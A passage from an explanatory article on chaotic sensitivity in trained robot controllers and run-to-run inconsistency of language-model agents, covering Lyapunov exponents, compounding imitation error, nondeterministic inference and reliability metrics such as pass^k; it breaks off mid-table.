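$$|J(\theta)-J(\theta')|\le C\,\|\theta-\theta'\|^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda_1}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the *Hölder exponent*, and $C$ is a constant. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a Lyapunov exponent of 0.16, $\alpha$ is $0.01005/0.16$, or about 0.06. Halving the change to the weights lowers the bound by only about 4%. To halve the bound, the change would have to be about 60,000 times smaller.

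The formula for $\alpha$ comes from comparing how fast the gap between two trajectories grows with how fast the discount shrinks. An initial gap of 0.0001 takes about 58 steps to reach size 1. By then the discount has fallen to $0.99^{58}$, or 0.56, so 56% of the total discounted weight falls on the steps after the two trajectories have become unrelated. Making the initial gap ten times smaller delays the separation by only 14 steps.

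| Discount factor | $-\ln\gamma$ | Guarantee when $\lambda_1=0.16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | No cliffs |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | $\alpha\approx0.66$ |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | $\alpha\approx0.06$ |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | $\alpha\approx0.006$ |

A developer could restore the full guarantee by choosing a discount factor below 0.85, but a reward ten steps away would then count for less than a fifth of its full value.

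This result about the objective concerns changes to the policy's parameters, not a bump to a robot whose weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound separately for the return as a function of the starting state, but the practical consequences are different. A rough objective mainly causes trouble in training, because most algorithms follow its slope, and when a team replaces one snapshot of a policy with the next.

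The bound is also a worst case. Wang and colleagues construct a system that reaches it, which proves that no better guarantee is possible in general. But if every state earned the same reward, the objective would be flat, however chaotic the motion. Young and Pugeault therefore overstate the result when they say that the objective is a fractal, a shape that stays jagged however closely one looks, whenever $\lambda_1$ exceeds $-\ln\gamma$.

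In their experiments, they changed a policy's weights in steps of $10^{-7}$ and plotted the objective for an acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion. The curve became rougher as the discount factor rose, and at 0.99 it had no visible slope to follow. The objective for an ordinary inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, was close to a straight line. However, the plots add up only the first 1,000 rewards, and the paper notes that a finite sum is smooth when the physics is smooth. The acrobot's curve is therefore extremely jagged at the scale they tested, but not a true fractal.

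### Compounding error in imitation

A robot can learn by copying an expert instead of learning from reward. In *behaviour cloning*, developers record the expert's states and actions and train a network to predict the action from the state. The *loss* is the average distance between the network's actions and the expert's, measured one step at a time and only from states that the expert reached.

In deployment the copy has to live with its own mistakes. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action may be worse. Chaos concerns one policy that starts from two nearly identical states. With this *compounding error*, two nearly identical policies start from the same state, and the copy adds a fresh error at every step. If each error is $\varepsilon$ and the loop multiplies existing gaps by $g$, the gap after $T$ steps is

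$$\varepsilon\,(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^{T-1})$$

Consider two trajectories that start together, where each step multiplies the gap between them by $g$ and then adds a new error of $\varepsilon=0.0001$. With $g=0.9$, the gap never exceeds 0.001. With $g=1$, it reaches 0.1 after 1,000 steps. With $g=e^{0.16}$, it reaches 1 after about 47 steps, while a single initial error of the same size would take about 58.

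Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, tested this on Gymnasium's Walker2D under conditions that should have made copying easy. The expert was a trained network with no randomness, the data covered 1,000 of its runs, and the copy's network could represent the expert. The loss fell smoothly during training, but the returns swung sharply, even between copies a single update apart.

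The researchers then took one good copy and moved its weights in small steps along two directions. The loss changed almost linearly, while the average return over 20 runs varied erratically. A developer who chose between neighbouring copies by their loss could easily deploy a bad one. Neither larger networks nor unlimited fresh expert data reduced these swings, but making the updates less noisy did. The researchers therefore attribute the swings to noise from the random choice of training examples for each update, which the closed loop amplifies.

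Block and colleagues prove that a copy's shortfall in return can grow exponentially with the length of the run even in a linear system, which can't be chaotic. For example, suppose the expert's loop multiplies gaps by exactly 1 at each step. One copy corrects slightly too little and multiplies them by 1.01, while another corrects slightly too much and multiplies them by 0.99. The two copies take almost the same actions, so they have almost the same loss. Over 1,000 steps, though, the first multiplies a gap by about 21,000, and the second reduces it to almost nothing.

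Imitating a stable expert does not rule out this problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some smooth, stable systems with stable experts, any method that learns a suitably simple policy can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. The expert's exact corrections keep the system stable, but the copy only approximates them. These are worst cases, and real systems vary. Block and colleagues report that the swings were milder on some other simulated robots, and that in a separate test the effect was harmless on a simulated quadcopter, which flies smoothly and touches nothing. They suspect that the Walker's returns are so erratic because it falls. If the expert walks close to the point of overbalancing, a tiny change in the weights can make a copy fall.

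Errors compound more slowly when the actions are separate choices, such as the words a language model writes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* notes that they then grow at most polynomially with the length of the run. Suppose the copy departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and loses at most one point per step afterwards. The chance that it has departed by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected loss over the run is at most about $\varepsilon H^2/2$.

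One different word can still change everything that follows it. Block and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and had it continue the same opening after successive training updates, always choosing the most probable next word. After update 15,035, a boy and his dog fought over a ball. One update later, they shared it and a girl joined them. Two updates after that, the ball fell into a pit and a frog brought it back. The model's loss barely changed between these updates.

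## How unstable are trained controllers, and does it matter if the reward holds up?

The exponent of 0.16 in the last section's examples comes from measurements by Young and Pugeault in 2024. They trained 63 policies on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 with three seeds for each pair of task and algorithm. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and practises on runs that the model predicts. They estimated each policy's exponents as the last section described.

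### Seven tasks, three algorithms

Three of the tasks are simple, with only four numbers in the state. The policy has to move a point to a target, keep a pole balanced on a cart, or swing the pole up and then balance it. The other four tasks have 18 numbers in the state. In these, the policy has to make the Walker stand, walk or run, or make a two-legged Cheetah run.

SAC and TD3 had negative maximal exponents on the simple tasks, so small disturbances died away. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, all three algorithms had a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents, which Young and Pugeault classify as chaotic. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on the simple tasks too. The table gives Dreamer V3's average results, with the doubling time each exponent implies.

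| Task (Dreamer V3) | Score out of 1,000 | Maximal exponent | Steps for a small gap to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a target | 870 | 0.033 | 21 |
| Balance a pole | 979 | 0.025 | 28 |
| Swing up a pole | 781 | 0.015 | 47 |
| Walker, standing | 973 | 0.169 | 4 |
| Walker, walking | 949 | 0.161 | 4 |
| Walker, running | 646 | 0.135 | 5 |
| Cheetah, running | 738 | 0.034 | 21 |

The pole balancer and the standing Walker have almost the same score, but the Walker amplifies small errors nearly seven times as fast.

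In one demonstration, the researchers compared runs of a SAC-trained Walker that differed only by 0.0005 degrees in the torso's starting angle. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed substantially. An error growing exponentially at a rate of 0.18 per step would go from 0.0005 to 5 degrees in that time, so the result is roughly consistent with the measured exponents.

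With no controller, the maximal exponent was zero on every task, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the trained networks directly influence stability. Adding a network does change how the closed loop behaves, but this comparison doesn't show that the network's reactions amplify the errors. A Walker with limp joints collapses and lies still, while a walking one keeps swinging its legs and striking the floor, which could magnify small differences whatever drives the motors. A better baseline would replay the torques from a successful walk, starting from a slightly different pose, without letting the network react.

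### The Walker again, and a humanoid

Young and Pugeault published more measurements in April 2026 in *GIFT*, which proposes a way to stabilise policies and also reports how they behaved beforehand. The researchers trained the policies with SAC and PPO, using three seeds, and measured the exponents from 100 starting states.

| Task | SAC score | SAC exponent | PPO score | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
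| Walker, walking | 976 | 0.066 | 961 | 0.046 |
| Walker, running | 759 | 0.084 | 656 | 0.107 |
| Humanoid, standing | 937 | 0.065 | 84 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, walking | 920 | 0.192 | 28 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, running | 282 | 0.206 | 12 | 0.010 |

SAC's walking humanoid does its task well, yet a small gap between two of its runs doubles in fewer than four time steps. PPO's humanoids have much lower exponents, but they earn almost no reward. A humanoid that scores 12 out of 1,000 for running is probably on the floor, where small differences have little chance to grow. Choosing policies by their exponents alone would therefore favour ones that fail at the task.

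PPO's humanoids may not be chaotic at all, because their exponents are only slightly above the error to expect from a 1,000-step estimate.

PPO did learn to make the Walker stand. It scored 959 with an exponent of 0.008, while Dreamer V3 had scored 973 with an exponent 20 times as large. Two controllers can therefore stand about equally well but amplify errors at very different rates. Part of the difference may come from the simulator, because the 2026 paper used a newer version of the tasks.

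The seed could also matter a lot. For SAC's standing Walker, the average exponent was 0.043, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.012 to 0.075. A gap doubles in about 60 steps at the low end of that interval and in about nine at the high end. Three seeds are too few to establish where most policies lie.

### What the reward leaves free

Young and Pugeault attribute chaos partly to rewards that leave some dimensions of the state unconstrained. The Walker, for example, gets the same reward for walking with many combinations of hip, knee and ankle angles, so training doesn't push the policy to return to any particular combination after a disturbance.

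Some experiments by Rudd-Jones and colleagues support this account. They trained agents to control two simple mathematical systems that are chaotic when left alone. The reward depended on the system's distance from one chosen point, measured in every coordinate, and the agents learned to suppress the chaos.

Incomplete rewards explain only part of the chaos. Dreamer V3 had a positive exponent when balancing a pole, even though the reward there covers the entire state. Its trajectories kept circling in a small region around the best position without settling. The standing Walkers trained with PPO and Dreamer V3 had very different exponents despite having the same kind of reward. An incomplete reward allows chaos, but the algorithm, the seed and the robot's body must also affect whether it occurs.

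Training can also make a system more stable. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied policies with a memory, which they kept as they replayed the same maze or video game level. The researchers nudged the state slightly and compared the gap between the original and nudged runs before and after 1,000 steps. With trained policies the gap usually shrank, and with untrained networks it grew. The trained policies had settled into a repeating cycle and soon returned to it after a disturbance.

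Li and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to the restarts, which give the network the same observations at regular intervals. A restart also returns the game to its starting position, erasing any difference that has built up in the game's state. A Walker in the middle of a 1,000-step run has no such reset. These results are good evidence that trained policies are not always chaotic, but they don't cast doubt on the measurements of walking robots.

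### Chaos without falling

A chaotic controller might still do its job well. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) makes the same point about turbulent flows, where a tiny disturbance alters the flow at every later instant but may hardly change its long-term statistics. If a robot's speed, posture and rate of falling are predictable in this way, it may not matter to its owner that the exact position of its left foot a minute from now is not.

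In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) describe a simulated robot whose gait appears both stable and chaotic. The robot has a torso and two jointed legs, weighs 70 kg and learned to walk with PPO. The researchers recorded its state every time its left foot landed, for 250 gait cycles. The gait never settled into a repeating pattern, but the states stayed within a limited region and the robot did not fall. They based their description on the pattern of footfalls and did not calculate a Lyapunov exponent.

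They then trained a second policy while pushing the robot at random. Its gait was also chaotic, but it coped far better with pushes. When a push of 1,000 newtons, lasting 0.008 seconds, struck on 60% of gait cycles, the first policy lasted about 32 steps on average before falling, and the second lasted about 10,467. A developer therefore could not have predicted which robot would stay on its feet by checking whether its gait was chaotic.

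The maximal exponent measures how fast small gaps grow, but not how large they eventually become. A robot whose strides vary irregularly by a millimetre could have the same exponent as one whose strides vary by half a metre. Dreamer V3's pole balancer is a mild case, since its chaotic motion stays in a region where the reward is high. For most users, the size of the region the motion covers matters more than the exponent.

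People who doubt that chaos matters can also point out that many disturbances affect only timing. *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures* (Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues, 2021) uses simple walking models in which a disturbance along the gait cycle leaves the model slightly ahead or behind in its stride, but with the same gait. Two such walkers can look completely different at a given moment, with one on its left foot and the other on its right, even though nothing has gone wrong with either.

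In a regular gait, a shift in timing neither grows nor shrinks, so it contributes an exponent of zero and can't explain a positive one. Where the exponent is clearly positive, either the timing keeps drifting further apart or the strides change.

### When are the statistics predictable?

Rudd-Jones and colleagues give the statistical argument a mathematical form in their May 2026 paper. They compare the whole distribution of returns from one state with the distribution from a nearby state. Their measure of the difference is the *Wasserstein distance*, $W_1$, which is the average distance that returns would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a fixed first action, they derive the bound

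$$W_1\big(Z(s_1),Z(s_2)\big)\le\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,\|s_1-s_2\|$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the return distribution from state $s$, and $K_R$ limits how quickly the reward changes from one state to the next. $K_P$ limits how quickly the distribution of next states changes with the current state. The bound requires $\gamma K_P$ to be less than 1. For the return $G_T$ of a single run of $T$ steps, the corresponding bound is

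$$|G_T(s_1)-G_T(s_2)|\le K_R\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma K_f)^t\,\|s_1-s_2\|$$

where $K_f$ is the most that one step can multiply a gap between two trajectories.

The two bounds can be very far apart. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K_R=1$, an initial gap of 0.0001 and $K_P=0.9$, the two return distributions differ by less than 0.001. With the same $\gamma$, $K_R$ and initial gap, and $K_f=e^{0.16}$, the bound for single runs is about 2,000 after 100 steps. This bound is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because two returns can then differ by at most 100.

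The result gives no reassurance about the policies Young and Pugeault measured, because their simulator was deterministic. Each starting state leads to one return, so the distribution is a single number. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that in that case $K_P$ equals $K_f$ and the advantage disappears. They argue that real control problems nearly always contain some noise, which makes the distributions vary more smoothly.

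Noise may help less than this suggests. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their averages. Suppose gusts of wind shift the robot's next state by a random amount that doesn't depend on its current state. The distributions of next states from two nearby poses then have the same shape, and they are exactly as far apart as the two next states would have been without wind, so $K_P$ doesn't fall. To reduce $K_P$, the noise has to make the average next state change more smoothly with the current state, for example by making it partly random whether a toe catches the floor.

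An engineer can use the statistical approach without relying on this theorem. If a sensor measures the Walker's tilt to within a thousandth of a degree, the engineer can simulate 1,000 runs from poses within that range and count how many end in a fall. The count can be useful even if no single run is a good forecast, as long as the simulator resembles the real robot. Weather forecasters deal with uncertain measurements in a similar way.

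### Does the reward hold up?

Young and Pugeault tested this by treating the sequence of rewards in a run as a trajectory with its own Lyapunov exponent. The exponent was negative on the three simple tasks, so the rewards of nearby runs converged even when Dreamer V3's states did not. It was positive on the Walker and Cheetah tasks.

A positive reward exponent doesn't necessarily indicate harm. The Walker's forward speed rises and falls within each stride, so two Walkers that are out of step earn different rewards at almost every moment, but their totals over 1,000 time steps could still be the same.

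The reward totals are better evidence. The researchers took a Walker trained with SAC, nudged it by various small amounts in one fixed direction, and plotted the total reward for each nudge. Some nudges led to far lower totals than others, although the policy performed well on average. They argue that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly choosing disturbances that lead to the worst runs.

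The published scores make it hard to judge how often such bad runs happen, because those in *GIFT* are *interquartile means*, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. A robot that fell in a fifth of its runs could have the same interquartile mean as one that never fell. This matters particularly for SAC's humanoids, which Young and Pugeault say often fall over because of unstable motion, even though the walking humanoid still scores 920.

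### Where the exact path matters

A person working beside a robot needs to know where its limbs are about to be. Suppose its sensors are accurate to a millimetre and forecast errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.16 per step. The error reaches about 2.5 cm after 20 steps and 12 cm after 30. If the robot acts 40 times a second, 30 steps take three quarters of a second. That may be long enough to stop an arm before it hits someone, and each new measurement restarts the forecast. But a colleague could not safely walk between the robot's footsteps by relying on a schedule made well in advance.

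Timing can also decide whether a robot falls. Talele and Byl tested their push-trained policy with 20 kinds of push and found that some strong pushes destabilized the robot less than weaker ones at another point in the stride. They then gave the robot a 2% chance of a push in each gait cycle. It lasted about 4,900 cycles on average, or 41 minutes at roughly half a second per cycle. When they left out pushes in the first 0.1 seconds of the cycle, it lasted about 958,000 cycles, or five and a half days.

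A shift in the timing of a gait is therefore harmless only if nothing else happens at a particular time. Two Walkers half a stride apart have the same average speed, but if a door swings into both at the same moment, one may stumble and the other fall. A good estimate of how often the robot falls would help its owner decide whether to use it, but wouldn't help a bystander predict whether it will fall in the next ten seconds.

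Chaos also makes accidents harder to investigate. If a robot's log stores its state to four decimal places, a simulation that starts from the log will follow the real run for about 60 steps at an exponent of 0.16. Recording the whole run avoids this problem because it shows what happened without a simulation. Testing whether a repair would have prevented the accident is harder. Any change to the policy, even an irrelevant one, will soon send the robot along a different path, so the accident will probably not recur in a single rerun whether or not the repair works. The investigator has to compare how often the old and new policies fail over many runs.

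Proving that a robot is safe also becomes harder. One method starts with every state consistent with the sensor readings and calculates how far those states could spread. In a chaotic loop they spread exponentially, and the calculation soon includes almost everything the robot can do. Other methods don't follow individual trajectories. In the last section's one-number example with $\theta=4$, the motion is chaotic, but a line of algebra proves that the state never leaves the range from 0 to 1. If every state in that range were safe, the controller would be safe forever.

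### Is long-term prediction impossible?

Some of Young and Pugeault's claims about what chaos rules out are much stronger than others. In their conference slides, they state that nobody can accurately predict the long-term state from an approximate observation. This is true for the Walker in practice. With an exponent of 0.16, forecasting its state 1,000 steps ahead would require an initial measurement accurate to about 70 decimal places.

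The difficulty of long-term prediction depends heavily on the exponent, though. Dreamer V3's policy for swinging up a pole has an exponent of 0.015. If no further errors entered, an initial error of three ten-millionths would take the whole 1,000 steps to grow to size 1. Long-term prediction is extremely demanding in that case, but not impossible.

The 2024 paper also describes predicting long-term behaviour and guaranteeing worst-case performance as "impossible". Both claims are too broad. Behaviour includes averages and limits, which can be predictable even when the exact state is not, and the example with $\theta=4$ shows that a chaotic system can have a guaranteed worst case.

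Talele and Byl came close to such a guarantee for a walking robot. They mapped the states that their push-trained policy could reach under a given set of pushes and calculated the average time before a fall. With two kinds of 600-newton forward push, the calculated time was infinite, meaning the robot always recovered. The same was true with two kinds of backward push of that size. With all four kinds, the robot eventually fell, after about 32,260 steps on average. These results are useful forecasts for a robot whose individual steps are unpredictable, but they are not proofs, because the map treats similar states as identical, and small differences between states grow in a chaotic gait.

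### Small disturbances and large ones

A Lyapunov exponent describes the response to a nearly zero disturbance, but real robots also face larger ones, such as bumping into furniture. Jin and colleagues distinguish *local stability*, whether a walker returns to its gait after an infinitesimal disturbance, from *robustness*, the largest disturbance it can survive. They tested whether one predicts the other in two simple models of walking, with up to 2,800 combinations of settings in a single model. For a model with rounded feet, the exponent was not well correlated with the largest step or push the walker could handle. Only one of their measures, how much the foot's impact amplifies errors, was reasonably consistent across models.

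The evidence from human walking is similarly mixed. *Lower Local Dynamic Stability and Invariable Orbital Stability* reports positive exponents in the muscle activity of people walking normally, so positive exponents evidently don't prevent people from walking quite well. The exponents rose with speed, but a separate measure, which tracks whether disturbances shrink from one gait cycle to the next, stayed almost constant.

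The size of the exponent may still be informative. *Gait variability and local dynamic stability are exacerbated by age* (Moreno Jaramillo, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 adults in their late teens and twenties with 25 aged 65 or over. The older group had higher exponents on ordinary ground, on a treadmill, and on a treadmill with projected stepping targets. Earlier studies had linked higher exponents to a greater risk of falling, although Jin and colleagues put the accuracy of such predictions at 80% at best. Researchers estimate these exponents over short periods from recorded movements, which contain natural noise, so they are not directly comparable with those of simulated robots.

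All the measurements on trained robots come from simulators, which simplify friction and contact with the ground. A physical robot also has motor delays, flexible joints and sensor noise at every step, and these could make its motion either more or less sensitive than in simulation. A developer could take a high exponent in simulation as a reason not to rely on long forecasts or exact replays, but would still have to test the robot with pushes to find out whether it can withstand them.

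## Are language-model agents consistent from run to run?

A language-model agent carries out a task in steps. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a database query, other software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The model and its surroundings form a closed loop, like the Walker and its simulator. Such an agent often acts differently when given the same request twice. Different training seeds can't explain this, because both runs use the same weights.

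### How a model chooses its next word

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose next token can start an order lookup, pass the case to a human, ask a question or deny the request. If these options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, their probabilities at $T = 1$ are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The chance of an order lookup rises to 87% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 45% at $T = 2$.

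Even at temperature zero, a language model often writes different text in response to the same request. At this setting, the software makes no random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, so the model is a deterministic policy and should write the same text every time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A computer that works to about 16 digits calculates $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to $10^{20}$. The same computer calculates $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ as 0.1.

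*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes differences between runs to changes in how many requests a server processes together. A server handles many users' requests in a *batch*, and the size of the batch changes with demand. When the batch is large, each core in the graphics chip can work through a whole sum alone, but when it is small, the software splits a sum between several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers instead blame the chip's thousands of cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but according to the article, a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice produces exactly the same text.

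These rounding differences affect only the last digits of the scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can still change which token scores highest when the top two are almost tied. Small differences can likewise change which action a robot takes when its policy jumps between two tied actions.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

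The company then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. Only the server's operator can make this change, and it also has to account for factors other than batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect a model's answers, especially for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

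### From one word to a different course of action

A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, including its own earlier tokens. A different token may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can change the command an agent runs, and therefore the result the model reads next. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the agent's environment varies too. Fixing the random seed can't stop a web page from changing or a database from timing out.

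In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents vary from run to run. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each repair. They combined three models with two *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and ran each combination ten times on each problem at each of two temperatures. The resulting 60,000 runs averaged about 31 tool calls each. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different repairs.

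Across ten identical runs, each agent's total score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents. Total scores understate how much results on single tasks vary, because chance successes and failures largely cancel out over 500 tasks. For example, the total score of an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points.

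Other experiments also find that runs separate early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first differences came in the first two steps. But the timing depends on the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models use a search tool to answer 200 research questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 70B's runs first differed at the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

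Two runs that begin with the same step can still diverge later. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared an agent's reasoning before and after someone reworded its instructions. When the rewording changed the meaning and not just the presentation, the agent's first action tended to stay the same, but its reasoning diverged from the second step onwards.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two numbers. *Pass@k* is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ runs of a task, and *pass^k* is the probability that it succeeds in all $k$. If the agent's chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

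$$\mathrm{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big],\qquad \mathrm{pass}^{k}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

Because $p_i$ is not known exactly, researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. They estimate pass^k for that task as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ runs chosen from the $n$ in which every run succeeded.

Two agents can each succeed in 50% of runs even if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has a 50% chance of solving each task.

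| Number of runs, $k$ | Same half every time: pass@k | Same half every time: pass^k | Even chance on each task: pass@k | Even chance on each task: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Real agents fall between these extremes. The next table compares their measured pass^k with what it would be if each agent had the same chance of success on every task. The highest possible pass^k is the success rate in one run, which an agent reaches if it always solves the same tasks. The figures for the two coding agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues. Mehta cites the GPT-4o figures from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test.

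| Agent | Success in one run | $k$ | Pass^k with equal chances on every task | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o, customer service | 60% | 8 | 1.7% | 25% |

All three agents solve many tasks dependably, so their results are far from random. But requiring repeated success on a task cuts DeepSWE-preview's success rate by more than half and Devstral-2's by less than a quarter.

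### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an independent check. Each model attempted every task five times. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users change it.

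They calculate outcome consistency from the success rate $\hat p_t$ on each of $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If one run in five differs from the others, the score drops to 0.36, and if the runs split three to two, it drops to 0.04.

An agent that tosses a coin should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five tosses can't split evenly and sometimes all come out the same. If $C$ is the score the agent would get with unlimited runs, its expected score with $K$ runs is

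$$C+\frac{1-C}{K}$$

With five runs this equals $0.2+0.8C$, so a measured score of 0.6 corresponds to a true score of about 0.5. Measured differences between models are also a fifth smaller than the true differences. Any real progress is therefore a little larger than the published scores imply, but the same correction applies to every model, so it can't turn a flat trend into a steep one.

Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency by comparing each pair of runs in two ways. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the proportions of each action type, which is zero when the proportions match. The second is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one action sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each consistency score is 1 minus the average difference across pairs.

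Suppose a support agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy and pays the refund. In the next run, it checks the policy before looking up the order. The mix of actions is identical, so the measure of mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires replacing two of the three actions, so the measure of order is 0.33.

The tested agents scored much higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the sequence, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in sequence. The sequence measure also counts harmless swaps. Checking the policy before the customer's order may make no difference to the customer, but paying before checking either could be expensive.

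Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Overall reliability, which averages consistency with robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most of the progress was in the accuracy of stated confidence, and consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

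These results cover only one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

### Unclear instructions and changing plans

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (April 2026) studied why agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing are inconsistent. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so its results varied from run to run on about 42% of tasks.

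The researchers first removed the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using calculations that don't depend on batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another. OpenCUA, for instance, succeeded in 25.9% of single runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three. Since the models' calculations were repeatable, the remaining variation probably came from small differences in what appeared on the screen.

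For three stronger models, the researchers changed the tasks themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
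| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

Clearer instructions helped all three agents. An unclear request can have several reasonable readings, and an agent may follow a different one each time. But clarification also raised the success rate of single runs, so some of the gain doesn't come from greater consistency. We can measure consistency separately by how often an agent that succeeds once would also succeed in two further runs. With clearer instructions, this rate rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but fell from 70% to 69% for Kimi, which succeeded more often without becoming more consistent.

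The researchers wrote the clarifications with help from the program that grades the tasks, and the simulated user who explained each failure could also see grading information. Real users often can't describe what they want so precisely, so their gains will probably be smaller. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also found that agents were less consistent on ambiguous tasks. On one of its two measures, ambiguity affected consistency more than the choice among six models did.

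GPT-5 and Kimi benefited from being given a plan based on earlier runs, but Claude solved fewer tasks reliably with one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude tends to work by writing code, and their plan-writing software had trouble detecting the code's effects.

### Easy questions for the newest models

Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these experiments. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in November 2026, though on single questions rather than tasks with many steps. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

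The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When the researchers required four correct answers to each of a question's four variants, 16 in all, the average fell to 86%. The table shows where the drop came from.

| Model | One try | Same question, four out of four | Four variants, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
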